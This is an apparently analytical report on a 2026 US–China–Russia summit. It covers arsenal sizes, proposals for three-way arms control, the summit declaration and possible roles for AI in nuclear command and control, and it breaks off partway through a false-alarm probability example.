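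Trump returned to the subject of three-way arms control within days of taking office again in January 2025. That August, the Chinese foreign ministry called three-way disarmament talks neither reasonable nor realistic. In September, Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, and Trump said it sounded like a good idea. But by February 2026, when the treaty expired, Trump had rejected the extra year and called for "a new, improved and modernized" deal that includes China, according to *Putin, Trump, Xi to meet at APEC*. The treaty's expiry left the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in more than half a century.

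Daryl Kimball, executive director of the Arms Control Association, counts this among the opportunities Trump has squandered. In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he points out that Trump made no attempt to negotiate a successor to New START, and that neither Russia nor China was in negotiations with Washington by December. A two-country cap would have limited the US arsenal while China's grew, and American concern about that growth was one of the main obstacles to an extension, according to Perry World House (2026), a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania. But one more year under the old limits would have made little difference to Washington, since it could hardly have expanded its arsenal much in that time.

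Putin's proposal of a three-way meeting gave Trump a new chance to discuss nuclear weapons, which interested him more than discussing Ukraine there. "We would schedule a meeting based on the denuclearisation," he told reporters on 19 October, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump open to Putin, Xi trilateral summit* (2026). By 16 November he was less confident. He called arms control a "tough subject" because it was hard for any of the three to give up its weapons while other countries had them, according to Feng's *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands* (2026).

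Trump never made clear what kind of agreement he wanted. Averre quotes a White House spokesperson on reducing the number of nuclear weapons in the world, and Thomas DiNanno, the administration's senior arms control official, on limiting the build-up. Trump himself raised the idea of everyone getting rid of them. These goals would require three different treaties, and none of the descriptions includes a number.

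### The three arsenals

The estimates below come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists overview that its researchers have updated for 2026. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with aircraft that can carry them. The military stockpile includes deployed warheads and those the armed forces keep in storage. The total also includes retired warheads waiting to be dismantled.

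| Country | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| Britain | 120 | 225 | 225 |

The size of China's disadvantage depends on which warheads one counts. The American stockpile is six times as large as China's, and the Russian stockpile is seven times as large. Their total inventories, which include retired warheads, are eight to nine times as large as China's. Each country has more than fifty times as many deployed warheads as China, which keeps nearly all of its warheads apart from its missiles. The stockpile is the fairest basis for comparison because it excludes retired warheads and includes those that China could mount on its missiles in a crisis.

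These figures are less certain than they look. The same small group of researchers produces the estimates for the Federation, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), so agreement among the three is not independent confirmation. In March, the commander of US nuclear forces put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600, which is 200 more than the estimate in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). *World nuclear forces* also notes that the end of New START removed the official data on American and Russian deployments.

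China has never published the size of its arsenal. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates 620 warheads. This figure isn't fully independent of the Pentagon's estimate of more than 600, because the paper can match that estimate only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos, some of which China is still equipping.

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China would have to add roughly 75 to 95 a year to get there from 620, but Kristensen and Korda's estimate for SIPRI rose by only 20 during 2025. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the Pentagon's December 2025 report also described slower production, down from about 100 additional warheads a year, but the report kept its projection for 2030. An earlier projection of about 1,500 by 2035 has not appeared in the Pentagon's reports since 2022.

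As Kristensen and colleagues explain, the Pentagon seems to have simply assumed that China's arsenal would keep growing at its 2019–2023 rate. American intelligence has overestimated China before. A 1984 study projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and a 1999 study projected more than 460 by 2020, when the Pentagon counted only a little over 200. This time, anyone with commercial satellite images can see the silos. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, finds the figure for 2030 increasingly plausible. China probably has enough weapons material for about 1,000 warheads, but would need to produce more material to build many more.

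### China's argument and the American replies

China's first argument is that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, a point Mao Ning made when she refused disarmament talks in October. That would still be true in 2030 if China has 1,000 warheads by then, as the Pentagon projects. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), 1,000 warheads would be about a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile.

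The White House replies that China's stockpile is growing faster than the other two, and that this matters more than its present size. The American official who briefed reporters before the summit said it was time for China to step up to "the adult table". Some US officers go further and describe China as a future nuclear equal. When reminded of the warhead numbers, one former deputy commander of US nuclear forces said the military did not judge the matter by numbers alone. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that the present expansion will lead to parity.

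A better American reply is to count launchers. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 China already had more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. Many may be empty, but American planners can't be sure which, and China could fill them faster than it could build new ones. So "far smaller" is accurate for warheads but wrong for launchers, which an arms control treaty would normally limit.

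China also says that the countries with the largest arsenals must cut first. Trump gave his version of this demand in a Fox News interview on the morning of the summit, saying that China would stop building weapons if the United States cut its arsenal by 2,000, which was "a hard thing to do for me". The figure is Trump's and may be a loose paraphrase. A cut of that size would leave the United States with 1,700 weapons, still almost three times China's stockpile.

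The United States objects to cutting first because it has two rivals to deter. The Pentagon's 2026 defence strategy warns of a "simultaneity problem", in which adversaries might act together in several places, and Nicolò Fasola of the think tank RAND Europe told Averre that the concern extends to nuclear weapons. Russia and China together have about 5,020 warheads in their stockpiles, against 3,700 American ones. This is a serious argument against a large cut by the United States alone, but a weaker one against the joint cut with Russia that China has traditionally demanded, because a joint cut would also shrink Russia's arsenal, the larger of the two rivals' arsenals.

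The Arms Control Association noted that Xi's call to abolish nuclear weapons, made at the time of the summit, left out the usual condition of deep American and Russian cuts. He may have been signalling some flexibility, or he may just have wanted to avoid lecturing his guests as the host.

China's remaining objection is that an agreement preserving the present proportions would make it permanently the weakest of the three countries. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi finds this unacceptable, according to Meduza. An equal limit for all three would either require enormous American and Russian cuts or let China build many more warheads. The second outcome would be awkward for a government that says it "never has and never will" engage in a nuclear arms race, as quoted in The Wire China's *Why China’s nuclear ambitions are worrying the world*.

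Washington answered in November that it was not yet asking for a limit. The official who mentioned the adult table said the summit would, with luck, begin a conversation. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in the New START negotiations, suggested something similar to Averre: a framework committing the three countries to pursue disarmament talks, without ceilings or timetables. That would only postpone the objection about rank until somebody proposed a number.

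China probably has reasons for refusing besides its smaller arsenal. Feng reports that Chinese leaders distrust American motives and see calls for arms control as a way to hold back China's military. He also argues that Beijing has learned to win concessions on other issues just by attending talks, so an early agreement would make poor use of that leverage. A country with few deployed weapons also has more to lose by telling a rival where they are.

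### A ceiling, a percentage cut and a freeze

Suppose that the three governments did negotiate over their military stockpiles. The obvious methods of setting a limit produce very different results:

| Rule | United States (3,700) | Russia (4,400) | China (620) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling of 1,000 | Removes 2,700 | Removes 3,400 | May add 380 |
| Cut of 50 per cent each | Removes 1,850 | Removes 2,200 | Removes 310 |
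| Freeze at present levels | Adds none | Adds none | Adds none |

Under the common ceiling, the United States would give up 73 per cent of its stockpile and Russia 77 per cent, while China could still expand as much as the Pentagon expects it to by 2030. A higher ceiling would require smaller cuts but let China grow more. At 3,700, the United States would not have to remove anything, and China could expand its stockpile to six times its current size. To stop China from growing, the ceiling would have to be about 620, which would require the other two to give up more than four-fifths of their weapons.

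If all three countries halved their arsenals, the United States and Russia would remove far more warheads than China, but the ratios would not change. China would have 310 warheads, the United States 1,850 and Russia 2,200. China would also have scrapped most of the warheads it has added since 2020. Its gap with the United States would shrink from 3,080 warheads to 1,540. That would be a real gain if the aim is to reduce how many warheads could be fired at China, but China would still rank third.

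A freeze would require the least change now, because no country would have to dismantle anything. Kimball proposes that all five recognised nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces and the number of warheads on existing missiles and bombers. China would forgo about 380 projected warheads and be left with many silos it could not use. The freeze would also restrict the United States and Russia, since SIPRI expects both to deploy more warheads in the coming years. Of the three methods, a freeze would most plainly lock in China's inferiority, and it comes closest to what DiNanno said he wanted.

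All three methods require a trusted count to start from. New START inspectors counted warheads on missiles, and US–Russian treaties have never limited warheads in storage, where China keeps nearly all of its own. A three-way treaty would need a new kind of inspection, or the United States and Russia would have to accept China's declarations on trust.

### Russia's position

Russia was content with the two-country arrangement. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired lieutenant general who used to run the defence ministry's treaty department, told Averre that New START was "the ideal". Moscow has said it will keep to the treaty's central limits for now, according to Kristensen (2026). In November the Kremlin also presented itself as ready for disarmament talks. China's refusal meant nobody would test that offer.

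Buzhinsky argued that if Trump wants China in a treaty, Britain, France, India and Pakistan should be in it too. He no longer speaks for the government, and his list is longer than the usual Russian one. But Putin himself raised the British and French arsenals when he suspended New START in 2023, so that part of the demand has some official backing.

The warhead counts explain the interest. Britain, France and the United States together stockpile 4,215 warheads, close to Russia's 4,400. If Washington and Moscow accepted equal limits, British and French warheads would give NATO 515 more than Russia. The British and French totals may also rise, because Britain has lifted its ceiling to 260 and France ordered an increase in March. London and Paris regard their forces as national and already small, which resembles China's argument.

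Russia counts its opponents together, much as the United States does with Russia and China. Buzhinsky said that each country has its own object of deterrence. China's build-up worries Moscow less than it worries Washington, and Moscow may even welcome it. Kristensen told Breaking Defense (2025) that one part of Russia likes the build-up because it helps against the United States. Moscow therefore had little reason to press Beijing on Trump's behalf. Russia and China also both object to Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system, and Gottemoeller expects them to raise it in any future talks. A shield that stops a few hundred warheads would matter much more to China than to Russia.

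### Whether AI was the easier subject

A promise that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons is the same for a country with 620 warheads as for one with 4,400. Governments can make it without choosing between equal numbers and existing ratios, sending inspectors to count weapons at Chinese storage sites, or addressing the British and French arsenals and the empty silos. An agreement on AI in nuclear command and control therefore avoids the dispute over parity, though that may not be why officials took up the subject.

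No named official gave that reason, and none of the accounts of the South China Morning Post's story attributes it to the newspaper's sources. Among specialist sources, the Perry World House paper comes closest to supporting it. The paper suggests that cooperation might have more potential on AI in the nuclear domain than on other nuclear subjects, and doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three major nuclear powers. But it attributes that potential mostly to the general momentum behind AI safety and to China's standing as a leader in AI, and does not cite warhead counts as a factor. It also observes that governments find it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself.

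China's standing may be the more important half of the argument. It ranks third in warheads but is alongside the United States at the top in AI. Two days before the summit, Sergei Luzyanin, a professor at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, told Vesti that he expected Trump to push for China's inclusion in talks on strategic deterrence. He also predicted that the leaders would recognise the equal responsibility of all three powers in view of the dangerous spread of AI. The declaration did not bear out his prediction about AI, but Beijing could not have hoped to be described as an equal in a discussion of arsenals.

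Beijing also reportedly prefers discussing transparency about nuclear use to holding talks on strategic stability. In both reports China favors a subject that doesn't involve weapon numbers, so it may well be avoiding discussion of them. But both reports rely on the same anonymous sources, so they count as one piece of evidence.

Concern about parity does not seem to fully explain China's refusal, because China has also shown little interest in nuclear measures that don't involve counting weapons, such as launch notifications. It notified the United States before a test in September 2024, but according to Korda, the Pentagon reported in December 2025 that Beijing had "no appetite" for wider arms control discussions, including about a regular notification arrangement between the two countries. The talks that began in November 2023 ended over Taiwan, before anyone had proposed a limit.

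AI may also have been on the list for a simpler reason. Biden and Xi had endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in 2024, so the US and China already had wording they could reuse. Officials who need a result in a few weeks tend to start from language their leaders have accepted before. All three governments had previously endorsed the statement that nuclear war must never be fought, and its reaffirmation did reach the declaration.

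## What the leaders agreed on 19 November

Trump, Xi and Putin talked for 90 minutes at a round table in a hillside resort, according to The Star's *Once unthinkable, Trump-Xi-Putin summit makes Russia and Beijing the biggest winners* (2026). Trump had already met Xi and Putin separately that day. It was his third substantial meeting with Xi in 2026 and his first with Putin since they met in Alaska in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026).

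The meeting began with prepared statements in front of the press. After the journalists left, the leaders had a free discussion, which Putin said made a very good impression on him. RIA Novosti's *Путин подвел итоги встречи с Трампом и Си Цзиньпином* (2026) summarises his account, in which the leaders discussed three regional conflicts, shipping, the International Criminal Court, UN reform and the spread of nuclear weapons. Elsewhere in the press conference he added AI and the nature of democracy. That makes nine subjects, with an average of less than ten minutes for each after the opening statements, so the leaders can't have gone into much detail.

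The free discussion probably had little effect on the declaration, because much of the text matches what the leaders had planned to say. In opening remarks that Xinhua published before the meeting, Xi said that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and called on countries to keep to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and maintain strategic stability. All of these themes are in the joint text. Trump attacked "rogue globalist organizations" in his opening remarks (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*), and the declaration includes a complaint about the International Criminal Court.

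### UN reform, fuel and the criminal court

The declaration has a short preamble and four numbered clauses. In the preamble, the leaders thank China for hosting and commit themselves to "maintaining strategic stability and international security" (English text released by Xinhua).

In the first clause, the three countries commit to reforming the United Nations so that it responds better to global challenges and conforms to its "fundamental mission of international peace and security". They don't name any reforms, and they couldn't carry out a major one by themselves. Amending the UN Charter requires the approval of two-thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so Britain or France could block an amendment.

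In the second clause, the three countries "plan to increase" the production and supply of refined petroleum products, such as diesel and petrol, and reaffirm the importance of stable energy flows. Press reports often shortened this to "oil supplies", but the planned increase covers only refined products. The clause has no quantities or dates. The background was the war with Iran, which had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, but neither the war nor the strait is in the text.

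The third clause concerns courts. The leaders attached the highest importance to state consent and to "respect for immunities of State officials", and agreed that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction. State consent means that a court should have power only over countries that have accepted it. None of the three countries belongs to the International Criminal Court, whose founding treaty allows it to try even heads of state. The court has issued a warrant for Putin, and Washington objects to its warrant for the former Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu (Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani, 2026, *Takeaways from the historic summit among Trump, Xi and Putin*).

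Several reports said the leaders agreed that officials should be immune from prosecution. The actual wording is a little weaker, because a government can respect immunities and still dispute which ones exist. The clause is still the most pointed of the four and the only one that criticises an institution by name.

### The nuclear clause

The fourth clause has two sentences, of which only the second is new. In the first, the leaders "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan used these words in his January 1984 State of the Union address. He and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev put them in a joint statement after their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985.

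The Geneva statement went much further than the Shenzhen one. Reagan and Gorbachev added that neither side would seek military superiority. They endorsed the principle of halving their nuclear arms, "appropriately applied", and negotiators were already working on a treaty. They also asked experts to study centres for reducing nuclear risk. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to set up such centres and have since used them to exchange missile launch notifications. A vague sentence about risk reduction can therefore lead to something practical, though after Geneva officials had a specific proposal to study.

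The leaders of the five recognised nuclear powers repeated the sentence on 3 January 2022. They also said that nuclear weapons should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression and prevent war, and that they did not target their weapons at one another. The three leaders in Shenzhen did not repeat either point. Russia invaded Ukraine less than two months after the 2022 statement, and three days later Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto higher alert.

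Putin could give that order without openly contradicting the statement, because the sentence rules out very little. A government can believe that nobody would win a nuclear war and still threaten one to deter an enemy. It can also keep the option of using nuclear weapons first, as the United States and Russia do. The sentence still has some value as a shared public standard, because other governments can quote it to a leader who makes nuclear threats.

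In the new sentence, the three countries promise that they "will conduct a dialogue" on lowering nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. This is firmer than the "plan to" in the fuel clause, but the leaders gave no date, venue or list of topics for the talks. They also did not say whether they would send ministers, ambassadors or mid-level experts.

The five recognised nuclear powers have discussed risk reduction among themselves, on and off, for years, but a group of three without Britain and France is new. For China, this is also a modest step towards resuming the kind of talks it dropped after November 2023. But China has not agreed to discuss the size of its arsenal, and Reuters noted that the declaration does not mention negotiating a three-way treaty on reductions.

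Reducing nuclear risks is harder than preventing proliferation, the other half of the promise, because it involves the three governments' own forces. Preventing proliferation mostly concerns other countries, such as Iran, and the three already have a treaty on it. Reducing nuclear risks could cover hotlines, launch notifications or the role of AI in nuclear command and control. The governments could therefore use the clause to take up AI again, though nobody has publicly proposed this.

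### The Chinese, Russian and American copies

Each government named its own country first in the title of its copy. The Kremlin's title lists Russia, China and the United States in that order, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия, США и Китай приняли декларацию по итогам трехсторонних переговоров* (2026). It also calls the document a declaration *o mire* ("on peace"), while both English copies use "toward peace", which is slightly more modest because it suggests that peace is still some way off.

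RIA Novosti quotes a sentence from the preamble that closely matches the English text, and it summarises the four points in the same order. In shortening the text, the agency kept the dialogue on nuclear risks but left out proliferation. There is no sign that one government published a promise, about AI or anything else, that the others left out.

### The reported subjects and the finished text

Only one of the subjects that the press had reported in the second week of November reached the declaration:

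| Subject reported beforehand | In the declaration | In public remarks about the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command and control | No | Putin mentioned AI and security in general |
| AI in critical weapons systems | No | Putin mentioned AI and security in general |
| Ban on AI cyberattacks on nuclear command | No | – |
| Joint statement against nuclear war | Yes, clause 4 | Xi used the same sentence in his opening remarks |
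| Denuclearization, or cuts in arsenals | No | Trump spoke of reducing the number of weapons |
| Transparency about nuclear use | No | – |
| War in Ukraine | No | Putin said the leaders discussed it |
| North Korea | No | Putin said they discussed the Korean peninsula |

The account from the South China Morning Post's sources was a poor guide to the document as a whole. None of the reports of the newspaper's story mentioned the clauses on fuel or the International Criminal Court. The Seoul daily Segye Ilbo had mentioned "global governance", which fits UN reform but is very general. The sources may have known only about the nuclear part of the negotiations, or the other clauses may have been added during the last eight days.

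### What Putin said about AI

Putin is the only one of the three leaders to have said in published remarks that AI was discussed at the three-way meeting. At his press conference that evening, he said that AI creates both opportunities and threats, and that "we talked about this too" (Васильева, 2026, *Путин рассказал, что обсуждалось на трехсторонней встрече в Шэньчжэне*). He said that, on the whole, everyone agreed on the need to pay attention to "certain areas" of the use of AI to prevent any threats to security (RT, 2026, *Путин назвал безопасность главным условием развития ИИ*).

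Putin's mention of AI at the press conference is better evidence than anything published before the summit, because he attended the meeting and spoke on the record within hours. It is easy to miss because the Arms Control Association left AI out when it used the same press conference to list the meeting's subjects.

But the remark doesn't show that the leaders discussed nuclear weapons and AI together. "Certain areas" might mean nuclear command, or it might mean cyberattacks, autonomous drones or AI that helps terrorists make weapons. The setting suggests that the remark was part of a general answer about technology. The weekly newspaper Argumenty i Fakty headlined its report of the press conference with Putin's view that Russia has a global advantage in AI (*Путин отметил глобальное преимущество РФ в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, 2026). "Everyone agreed on the need to pay attention"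 also describes a very weak agreement.

Trump described an understanding on AI guardrails only between himself and Xi. Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi briefed the press that evening, but Xinhua's report of his remarks, *China-Russia-U.S. summit a landmark to go down in history* (2026), does not mention AI. So only one participant has said that the three leaders discussed AI, and no published account describes what any of them proposed.

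On 26 November, Putin told an AI conference that broad international cooperation on using AI, "including in the social sphere", had been a focus of the APEC summit, according to Prime's *Путин рассказал, что на саммите АТЭС обсуждалось сотрудничество в области ИИ* (2026). He was referring to the meeting of all 21 members and to civilian uses of AI. He didn't mention any understanding with Trump and Xi on AI and nuclear weapons, but that is only weak evidence that there was none, because a speech about AI for the public good is not an obvious place to discuss nuclear command.

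### Why AI is missing from the declaration

One possible reason is the lack of an agreed agenda, which the Financial Times had reported three days before the summit. This would explain why the conversation moved across nine subjects. It explains the declaration less well, because officials exchanged drafts of it whether or not they had an agenda, and they included a mention of petroleum products. If all three governments had wanted a sentence on AI, they could have added one in the same way.

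Another explanation is that China wanted general language. Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, told Kurtenbach and colleagues that Beijing's priority was to steer the meeting away from specifics. The finished text contains no numbers or deadlines, which supports her view. A ban on AI cyberattacks would have been too specific for such a document. But a sentence on keeping nuclear decisions under human control would have been no more specific than the one about nuclear war, and Xi had already accepted such a sentence in a 2024 statement with Biden.

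Chinese officials also seem to like the subject. Three days before the summit, Alexei Maslov, head of the Institute of Asian and African Countries at Moscow State University, called AI a very likely topic because China was "constantly" talking about it. He said that Chinese laws on the ethical use of AI, including in security, were meant to leave key decisions to people. *Эксперт назвал одну из важных тем, которую обсудят в Шэньчжэне* (Кондратьева, 2026) reported his comments. Maslov is an outside observer, but his comments make a general Chinese objection to the topic less likely.

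The governments may instead have moved AI to talks between Washington and Beijing, though no official has described such a move. Trump's remark about guardrails fits this explanation, as does the new US–China dialogue on AI that his treasury secretary had been discussing in public. The timing fits less well, because the treasury secretary spoke the day before the South China Morning Post published its story. Officials were therefore reportedly considering AI as a three-way subject when the two-way channel was already under discussion. Moving the nuclear part to that channel would also have excluded Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal of the three.

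The press may also have overstated the story from the start. No other outlet had confirmed what the South China Morning Post's anonymous sources said about AI, and even they called it only a possible area of consensus. By the day of the summit, a live blog in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer was describing the meeting as a summit on Ukraine, Iran and AI (Mithun MK and Fathima Zahra H, *APEC Summit LIVE*, 2026). Putin's remark counts against the idea that the Post's sources invented the topic, but it is consistent with officials having discussed AI without ever coming close to a text.

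That milder version seems the most likely, and the talks might have stopped there because time was short. The drafters could reuse an agreed sentence on nuclear war, but Russia had apparently never joined the American and Chinese sentence on AI. Officials would have had to get all three governments to approve new wording within a few days, and on 16 November they were still waiting for Washington's reaction to the existing drafts. An objection from Moscow or Washington would explain the absence equally well, but nobody has reported one, and only the drafts could settle the question.

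### Reactions

Trump told NBC that the summit was "a 12" on a scale of zero to ten, Reuters reported. When Fox News asked what headline he wanted from the meeting, he said he had "already gotten the headline" and explained that he meant his good relationship with China. His stated goal had been denuclearization, but Lotz found no specific reductions in the declaration and no timetable for negotiating any.

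Putin was more careful, saying there had been mutual understanding, "if not agreement", on several key subjects and that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. His spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Ukraine had not been the main topic of the three-way talks. In remarks carried by Xinhua, Xi said the "seeds planted" at the meeting would bear fruit.

Wang made the largest claims, calling the meeting a "peace summit" and saying the leaders had agreed to prevent conflict and confrontation and to build relations based on "peaceful coexistence, overall stability and balanced development", according to Xinhua. These phrases are not in the declaration and are close to the language Beijing uses for its own foreign policy, so they are better read as China's interpretation of the meeting than as further commitments by Trump and Putin.

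The Chinese government also had to respond to commentators who had called the summit "Yalta 2.0", after the 1945 conference at which Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled much of the post-war order without the smaller countries concerned. Xinhua's *Shenzhen "peace summit" underscores shared responsibilities of major countries* (2026) blames the comparison on an "old mindset of power politics" and denies that the leaders were deciding other countries' fate. This in effect contradicted Xi's guests, since Putin had told journalists that today's conflicts would require accepting realities, as at Yalta, and Trump also invoked Yalta after the summit.

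Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the sentence on nuclear war as "positive" but told Reuters, "We need much more than rhetoric." He wanted disarmament diplomacy to resume. The fourth clause deserves this criticism, because its only new action is a conversation without a date.

Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, thought the clause on courts was the most interesting part. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," he said. He thought Putin had got more out of the day than Trump, because Putin had escaped from pariah status while Trump gained a photo opportunity he didn't need. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Democrats in the US Senate, called the summit "a historic embarrassment" and a betrayal of the United States. Such harshness was predictable from a political opponent of Trump, whose party had just lost control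 of Congress, but Eyal has no such stake in criticising him.

### Follow-up by early December

Wang said after the summit that the three countries would stay in contact at working level, Reuters reported. He also promised that China would work with Russia and the United States to carry out what the leaders had agreed, according to RIA Novosti's *Ван И: КНР будет работать с Россией и США над построением лучшего мира* (2026). Neither report gives a date for the nuclear dialogue. Putin said he would very much like a follow-up to the meeting, but that only God knew what would happen next.

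The Arms Control Association wrote in December that neither Russia nor China was negotiating with Washington on nuclear arms, but it is too early to say that the promised dialogue has failed. When Biden and Putin met in Geneva in June 2021, they reaffirmed the same sentence on nuclear war and announced a dialogue on strategic stability. Their officials first met six weeks later. At that pace, the three governments would hold their first session around the end of December 2026. However, the 2021 dialogue involved two countries with decades of practice, and Washington suspended it after Russia invaded Ukraine.

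Trump and Xi could talk earlier, at the G20 summit planned for December in Florida. They could name negotiators or set a date there, but anything involving all three countries would need Moscow's agreement.

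## Where AI enters nuclear command and control

None of the three governments says it wants AI to give the launch order, but all three probably have uses for AI in the warning and planning that come before the order.

Computers have helped run nuclear forces since the 1950s, so "AI" has to mean something narrower than automation. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) uses the term mostly for systems that have learned from large amounts of data, rather than systems that follow rules written in advance. A trained system can pick out patterns that nobody thought to describe, but it is less predictable in situations unlike its training data, and a real nuclear attack would be very unlike that data.

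The public record is uneven. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, found far more official material on the United States than on China, and did not cover Russia. Even for the United States, her survey includes systems in which AI "may have been" used, so not every system listed is confirmed to use it.

### Warning and intelligence

In early warning, trained software could tell a missile's exhaust from a wildfire or a sunlit cloud, combine satellite and radar data, and estimate where the missile will land. The commander of US nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret large amounts of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). A year earlier, the previous commander, General Anthony Cotton, had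 told the Senate that there was still a "gap" to bridge before AI entered the nuclear systems themselves. The command may have adopted AI quickly in the intervening year, or the new commander may have meant analysis at headquarters. It is unclear from either statement whether a trained model helps to judge if an attack is under way.

A Chinese state missile manufacturer has worked since 2015 on using deep learning to recognise targets and combine data from several radars, according to Saalman. Researchers at the air force's Early Warning Academy have reportedly used AI to predict the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which are hard to track because they manoeuvre in flight. But research at an academy is weak evidence of what warning centres actually use. Little is publicly known about machine learning in Russia's warning network.

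Intelligence analysts watch missile bases and submarine ports for days or weeks, and AI could go through far more images and intercepted messages than they can. The Chinese military has ordered a system for processing text in several languages. A mistake here seems less dangerous because there is time to correct it, but it can affect how officers interpret a later alarm. If analysts have spent a week telling a president that the enemy is preparing to strike, a doubtful satellite signal will seem much more credible.

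### Advice, plans and targets

Decision support could range from a one-page summary of the warning data to a ranked list of responses with a forecast of how the enemy would react to each. In December 2024 the Pentagon announced trials of generative AI for uses including command and control and decision support, but it didn't mention nuclear decisions. The Chinese army has bought a machine-learning platform for decision-making, also with no stated nuclear purpose. Nobody outside these governments knows whether the people who would advise a leader on nuclear use receive summaries written by a language model.

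Planners match weapons to targets long before a crisis and revise the plans as missiles move or submarines return to port. AI could do much of this faster. The president would normally choose from options that planners have prepared, so software that helps write those options has some influence on the choice even if it is switched off when the president decides. Daryl Kimball similarly warned in the Arms Control Association speech that speed could weaken human oversight of both the plans and the decisions. None of the three governments has published an account of whether AI helps write its nuclear plans.

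### Communications and the launch order

AI could detect an intruder in a communications network or reroute a message when an attack has cut the usual links. Saalman writes that AI may help find faults in systems including the US Air Force's nuclear communications equipment. The Chinese military reportedly ordered an AI platform for detecting cyber threats in 2020, but the order doesn't show whether the platform protects nuclear links.

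AI may also reach nuclear communications indirectly. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to connect the sensors and forces of all the US armed services, includes nuclear command and control, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The plan relies on AI to sort and interpret incoming data. A model built for conventional battles could therefore affect the information nuclear commanders see, even if nobody decided to put AI into nuclear command.

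AI is least useful for executing a launch order. Existing equipment encodes and transmits the order, and a trained model would add little unless a government wanted weapons to fire without a leader's decision. In the United States, only the president can authorise nuclear use. In China, the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, holds that authority and would probably send orders directly to the launch units. Russia told the 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. This policy statement doesn't show which steps Russia has automated.

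### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closer to automating a nuclear launch than any other country is known to have. It put a system called Perimeter on duty in 1985, when Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes, before they ordered retaliation.

Former Soviet officers, above all Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Perimeter, later described how the system operated. The General Staff switched it on in a crisis. Sensors then monitored Soviet territory for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions, while other equipment checked whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If there had been explosions and the links had failed, the system passed the authority to launch to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and, as they fly over the country, broadcast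 launch orders to the surviving missiles.

In this version a person still takes the final step. Yarynich said that the Soviet leadership had considered a fully automatic version, with no crew, and rejected it. Other accounts describe a system that can run without people, which is where the nickname "Dead Hand" comes from. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and they don't know how Russia has modernised the system since. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was on duty. In July 2025 former president Dmitry Medvedev reminded Trump of the "Dead Hand" during an online quarrel, and Trump announced the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

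*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Perimeter as a precedent for automating launch decisions and suggests that automation could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If Yarynich was right, the precedent is less direct, because the machine determined who had the authority to fire and the crew did the firing. The machine also followed fixed rules rather than learning from data. But the crew would have had little control over the decision, because they would have had almost no information beyond the machine's conclusions.

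Yarynich thought that Perimeter made war by mistake less likely. He argued that leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths could wait to see whether anything exploded instead of firing on an uncertain warning. The argument is serious, but it depends on the sensors never registering an accident as an attack while communications were also down.

### What an alarm is worth

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose that a warning system examines 1,000 suspicious events a year and that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 per year. Any single event then has a one-in-a-million chance of being an attack. Suppose also that the detector recognises 99.9 per cent of attacks and wrongly raises the alarm for 0.1 per cent of harmless events. (All these numbers are invented for illustration.)

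In a thousand years the system would examine a million events. One would be an attack, which it would almost certainly catch. The other 999,999 would be harmless, but about 1,000 of them would set off the alarm. This is roughly one false alarm a year, and when the alarm sounded, the chance of a real attack would be about 1 in 1,000.

In general, if *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, *s* the share of attacks that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless events that it flags, then:

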